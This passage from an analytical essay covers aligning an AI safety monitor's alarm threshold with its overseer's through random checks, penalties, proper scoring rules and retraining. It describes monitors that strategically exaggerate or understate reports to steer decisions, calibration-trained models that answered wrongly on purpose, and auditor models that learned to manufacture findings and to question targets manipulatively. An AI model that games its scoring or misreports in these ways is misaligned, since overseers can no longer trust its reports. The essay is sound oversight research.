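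This gain disappears abruptly if the bias is slightly larger than the overseer thought, because above 0.125 the monitor does better by exaggerating and honest reporting of four levels breaks down. With three levels, it would stay honest up to a bias of about 0.17, and her loss would still be only 0.009. Blurring the monitor's view is the harder problem. An overseer controls what her monitor reads much more fully than a manager controls what an expert knows, and she can easily hide parts of a log. But that doesn't sort sessions into quarters by seriousness, and any software that could do so would be a better monitor than the one she has.

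## Can checks, penalties and training bring the monitor's threshold into line?

Quotas, delegation and second monitors do not change the monitor's aims. An overseer who can influence the monitor's training can also try to change those aims. She can penalise its mistakes, reward it for reporting honest probabilities, or retrain it on cases whose true status she knows.

### Random checks

To penalise misses as well as false alarms, an overseer has to check some sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose she checks every flag and charges the monitor a penalty F for each false alarm. (F stood for the false-alarm rate earlier.) She checks each silent session with probability q and charges M for each miss she discovers. If the probability of harm is p, flagging brings an expected penalty of (1 − p)F, and silence one of pqM. A monitor that only minimises its penalties therefore flags when

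p > F / (F + qM)

This is the cost threshold with the cost of a miss multiplied by the chance that she discovers it. If she never checks silent sessions, the threshold is 1 and the monitor has no reason to flag anything.

Suppose the overseer sets F, the penalty for a false alarm, at 1 and wants a threshold of 10 per cent. If she checked every session in which the monitor stayed silent, M, the penalty for a missed problem, would need to be 9. If she checks only 2 per cent of those sessions, M must be 450. With the same rate of checking, a threshold of 1 per cent would require an M of 4,950.

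The general rule is to divide the penalty by the probability of a check. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions she is unlikely to pick, unless those questions count for more when she does pick them. An overseer can likewise check some silent sessions more often than others. She might check 20 per cent of those in which an agent touched sensitive systems, with a penalty of 45, and 1 per cent of the rest, with a penalty of 900. But she can't skip any kind of session entirely, because the monitor would then have no reason to be accurate about it.

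Reviewers can miss harm in the sessions they check. If they recognise only half of the harmful sessions they open, the effective q falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and a penalty of 450 gives a threshold of 0.18 instead of 0.1.

The formula also assumes that the monitor has no other interest in what the overseer does. But the strategic monitor, with its threshold of 0.2, gains p − 0.2 from each investigation in the units used earlier. A penalty of 0.6 for each false alarm raises its threshold to the overseer's threshold of 0.5, and she doesn't need to check any silent sessions. A reticent monitor with a threshold of 0.8 must instead be penalised for misses, by about 30 for each one discovered if she checks 2 per cent of silent sessions. Penalties are therefore much easier to apply to an alarm-prone monitor, because the overseer finds its mistakes in work she does anyway.

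She has to know the monitor's own threshold to choose these penalties. If the alarm-prone monitor's threshold is really 0.1, the penalty of 0.6 moves it only to 0.44. She can reduce this problem by making both penalties large compared with the monitor's own stake. With F and qM both at 10, a threshold of 0.1 moves to 0.48 and a threshold of 0.2 moves to 0.49.

### Large, rare penalties in training

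Training a model with a penalty of 450 that almost never occurs is hard. For a session with a 10 per cent chance of harm, flagging and silence both bring an average penalty of 0.9, but flagging brings a penalty of 1 nine times in ten, while silence brings one of 450 once in 500 times. Estimating the average penalty to within about 10 per cent takes 11 sessions in which the monitor flags, but about 50,000 in which it stays silent.

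In the coding example, the reticent monitor misses 33 harmful sessions in every 100,000. About half the time, checking 2 per cent of silent sessions finds none of these misses. The monitor is then penalised for about 220 false alarms and no misses, so that round of training pushes it toward silence. In other rounds, the penalty for a single discovered miss outweighs the penalties for all the false alarms.

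Developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, which can undo the overseer's correction to the threshold. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) shows that an upper bound on the noise in training rises with the largest reward, and notes that truncating rewards to between −1 and 1 can help. If a developer truncated the penalty of 450 to 1, the monitor's threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.98. *R1-Reward* (2025), a method for training models that grade other models' output, excludes extremely negative results, and a filter like that might discard every discovered miss. *S³-R1* (2026) instead limits how strongly a bad result can change the model.

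Developers have good reason to use such limits. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a model trained without a limit improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on a mathematics test within 100 steps, then got sharply worse around step 150 as its updates exploded in size. Rare penalties are an obvious way to produce very large updates, though that experiment didn't involve them.

A common training method has the model respond several times to the same case and compares the rewards within the group. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the model learns nothing when all the responses earn the same reward. That would happen whenever the monitor stays silent in every response and nobody checks the session. Some versions divide the rewards by their spread within the group, so in a harmful session that someone does check, a penalty of 450 for silence has the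 same effect as a penalty of 1.

A developer can avoid most of this by training the monitor on cases already known to be harmful or harmless. Every miss is then detected, so a penalty of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm gives a threshold of 0.1. She can get the same threshold by keeping both penalties at 1 and showing the monitor each harmful case nine times as often. However, the known cases may be easier than real ones, especially if she planted the harm herself.

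### Penalties while the agents change

The right penalties can also depend on the agents that the monitor checks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied an auditor that earns a reward for each fault it catches, and pays for each false alarm and each audit. It does best to audit only when the chance of a fault exceeds

(false-alarm penalty + audit cost) / (reward for a catch + false-alarm penalty)

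As the model under review improves, the chance of a fault drops below this level and the auditor stops checking. If the model gains from cutting corners, it then has a reason to start cutting them again. Under Agarwal and colleagues' assumptions, no fixed set of rewards reliably sustains good work with few audits, so they used a program that keeps switching between eight sets of rewards according to the results.

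Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of a small coding model. One wrote programs or declined to, and the other wrote tests meant to expose bugs or stayed silent. With adaptive training, the share of problems that the first model answered with faulty code fell from 62 to 29 per cent. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the adaptively trained model gave fewer faulty answers than the others, but it declined so many problems that it scored below the original model on the researchers' measure of overall value. They suggest recalibrating that measure for the new problems. An overseer who trains a monitor on one kind of session and uses it on another would probably need to recalibrate too.

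### Rewarding honest probabilities

Penalties on flags set a single threshold. An overseer who wants probabilities, so that she can set the threshold herself, can use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to an honest report. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier rule. If the monitor reports a probability r, its penalty is (1 − r)² when the session is harmful and r² when it is harmless. The expected penalty is

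p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The monitor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if it reports r = p. For a session with a 30 per cent chance of harm, an honest report of 0.3 brings an expected penalty of 0.21, and a report of 0.5 brings 0.25. Squaring is essential because, if the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the monitor would do best to report 0 for every session with a chance of harm below one half.

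Scoring rules are closely related to penalties on flags. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, start from a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so that answering raises the expected score only if one's confidence is above t. They prove that adding up such quizzes over a range of thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. An overseer could therefore give most of the weight to thresholds near her own, where an error in the monitor's score is most likely to change what she does.

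Tan and colleagues also show how training on these rules can go wrong. They trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence. When they rewarded the models only for accurate confidence, the models got nearly every answer wrong, because a model that gives wrong answers and states no confidence in them is perfectly calibrated. Adding a reward for correct answers helped, but not if accurate confidence was still weighted too heavily. In one such case, the model got 53 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones right on a reading test, compared with 63 and 21 per cent for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

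A monitor that reads finished logs can't use this trick, because it can't change whether a session was harmful. But another of their findings does apply to it. Some proper scoring rules penalise overconfidence more steeply than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Honest reporting is the best strategy under all of them, yet the trained models mostly erred in the direction with the milder penalty. An overseer's choice of scoring rule can therefore give her monitor a new bias.

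### When the monitor cares about the decision

A scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice only for a monitor that cares about its score and not about what the overseer does next. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. A forecaster related to the hall's owner may accept a slightly worse score to get the mayor to choose the hall.

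The alarm-prone monitor has the same incentive. Suppose it gains p − 0.2 from an investigation, the overseer investigates whenever it reports at least 0.5, and she scores its reports by the quadratic rule. It will report 0.5 for every session with p between 0.26 and 0.5. Even if she gives the score a hundred times as much weight, it will still exaggerate when p is between 0.45 and 0.5. She might notice the cluster of reports at exactly 0.5, but if she raised her threshold, the reports would cluster at the new one.

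Boutilier proposes deducting from the expert's score whatever the expert gained from the decision. For this monitor, the overseer would deduct 0.8 when she investigates a harmful session and add 0.2 when she investigates a harmless one. The monitor then gains nothing from an investigation and has no reason to exaggerate. Large deductions might make a human expert refuse to take part, but that isn't a problem for a developer who controls an AI monitor's rewards.

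But the overseer has to know the monitor's interests precisely. If she believes its threshold is 0.25 when it is really 0.2, the monitor still gains 0.05 from each investigation and will exaggerate every session above 0.28, nearly as many as with no deduction. If the score counts a hundred times as much, the monitor exaggerates only sessions above 0.48. The remaining misreports are close to her own threshold, where a wrong decision does her little harm. Boutilier adds that keeping her threshold secret can weaken the incentive to misreport but can't remove it.

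Scoring rules can fail even if the monitor has no interest in the decision, because a report can change the outcome that determines its score. Suppose an overseer halts an agent whenever the monitor puts the chance of a data leak at 0.3 or more, and penalizes the monitor by the squared error of its report. A halted agent can't leak, so a report of 0.3 guarantees a penalty of 0.09, while an honest report of 0.7 would bring 0.49. An honest report of 0.2 would let the agent continue and bring an expected penalty of 0.16. The monitor therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting exactly 0.3 whenever it believes the chance of a leak is above 0.1.

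In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never accurate when reports influence outcomes. Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small, but only if the report's influence is limited, and an automatic halt at 0.3 makes that influence about as abrupt as it can be. An overseer can avoid the problem by scoring the monitor on what investigators find in the log up to the moment of the report, rather than on what happens afterwards.

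### Inflated but readable reports

If the overseer can't deduct the monitor's gains exactly, its reports will stay biased, but she may still be able to decode them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, shows how, and gives random audits as one possible reason why lying is costly. The earlier uniform Crawford–Sobel model, in which the monitor wants a response b stronger than the seriousness θ, can be extended with a penalty of k(r − θ)² for reporting r. If the overseer checks 2 per cent of reports and sets the penalty for those at 50 times the squared error, k is 1.

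The monitor exaggerates, but by an amount that she can work out:

θ = r − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kr/b))

With a bias of 0.12 and k at 1, the monitor reports a session whose true value is 0.30 as about 0.42, and the overseer correctly reads that as 0.30. The monitor gains nothing by exaggerating, but it can't stop, because the overseer expects inflated reports and would read an honest 0.30 as 0.19.

The monitor has to give each session a higher report than it gives milder ones, and eventually the reports reach the top of the scale. Every session above a cut-off in severity gets the top report of 1. The table shows the results for a bias of 0.12.

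| Strength of the penalty, k | Sessions that share the top report | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | Above 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | Above 0.56 | 0.007 |
| 1 | Above 0.83 | 0.0004 |

Delegating the decision with the best cap left a loss of 0.012, so at this bias listening to the monitor is better even with the weaker penalty. Kartik finds that once k reaches about a quarter, listening is better than delegating without a cap at every bias.

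The most serious sessions still all get the same report. Kartik notes that the monitor's reports can distinguish all of them if the scale leaves room above the highest honest report and the penalty is strong enough. With k at 1, the overseer could allow reports up to 1.12, even though no session's true seriousness exceeds 1. For a reticent monitor the pattern is reversed, so its reports are too low and a group of mild sessions all get a report of 0.

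To use the formula, the overseer must know both b and k. That is easier for penalties she sets herself than for a habit of honesty the monitor acquired in training. The language models that reported 0.30 as 0.42 in the cheap-talk experiment faced no explicit penalty, so the match between their reports and this example doesn't confirm the theory.

### Auditors that learned to manufacture findings

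The most direct evidence on training comes from *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog. Rosu and Wang trained an auditor, a language model that questions another model over many turns to find out whether that model behaves badly. An auditor has more influence over its findings than a monitor that reads logs, because its questions affect the evidence.

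They first rewarded the auditor for each investigation separately, in two ways. One reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, with ordinary production models as the targets. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to game both by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established. Auditors trained on the concern score pressured targets into confessing or failed outright, and the yes-or-no reward led to aggressive, manipulative questioning.

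The first reward could almost be expected to produce this result, since it encourages alarm whether or not the alarm is justified. The second reward's failure is more instructive. Every target contained something to find, so a confident accusation was never a false alarm, and the auditor could earn the reward without doing the work that should have supported the accusation.

Rosu and Wang then switched to pairwise rewards, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. These were harder to game. As with rankings, the auditor can't gain by making every investigation sound alarming. But comparing two investigations of a target with something planted doesn't teach the auditor when not to raise an alarm. Rosu and Wang also had to mix in targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. In the best version, these made up half of each training batch.

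They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and compared it with the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 (4.6 before training) | 13.1 |

The trained auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 throughout and ended at 99.6. Its realism also improved, although the training did not reward realism separately. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the best auditor had settled on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and compared the target's responses instead of pushing for a confession. Its skill also carried over to different auditing software and to harder targets, which had acquired their hidden behaviour through training.

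A score of 99.6 may not be enough where harm is rare. If it meant a false alarm on 0.4 per cent of harmless cases, an auditor that examined the 100,000 coding sessions would raise about 400 false alarms and catch at most 100 real cases. Half of the training targets were guilty, which may make the auditor too inclined to find guilt. A developer could include more harmless targets, or correct the scores for the difference in base rates. The auditor may also learn the judge's preferences. If the judge rates dramatic investigations as more convincing, pairwise rewards will favour them.

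### Retraining or correcting afterwards

When the monitor's bias is constant and its scores are usable, an overseer has little reason to retrain it. She can rescale the scores or move the cut-off in an afternoon, and reverse the change if it's wrong. Retraining is more attractive when she can't correct the reports afterwards, because the monitor gives only flags that she can't adjust, gives many cases nearly the same score, or distorts its scores to influence her decisions. If training removes the monitor's preference about what she decides, she no longer needs quotas or caps to work around it.

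But she can't keep using the old error rates for a retrained monitor. A monitor trained to catch one kind of misbehaviour can still miss most of another, as a copy of Qwen did, so she has to measure the new bias separately for each kind of harm she cares about. She can run the new monitor on her old labelled sessions, because a session's true status doesn't depend on which monitor reads it. She must have kept those sessions out of the training, and they must include some that the old monitor didn't flag.

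The developer's choice of what to reward matters as much as how often she retrains the monitor. Rewarding it when reviewers act on its reports gives it an incentive to influence them, and could turn a fixed bias into a strategic one. Repeated rounds might then produce the shifting exaggeration seen in simple learning programs. Rewards based on a session's true status don't create that incentive. None of these experiments started with a monitor that had strategic aims and tried to train them away, so it isn't clear how completely training would remove such aims, or whether the monitor would behave well only on cases that resemble its training.

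The overseer also doesn't need training to produce exactly the right threshold. If she trains the monitor to give honest, fine-grained probabilities and then freezes it, she can measure any remaining fixed bias and correct it in software. If she later changes her view of how bad missed problems are compared with false alarms, she only has to change the cut-off.
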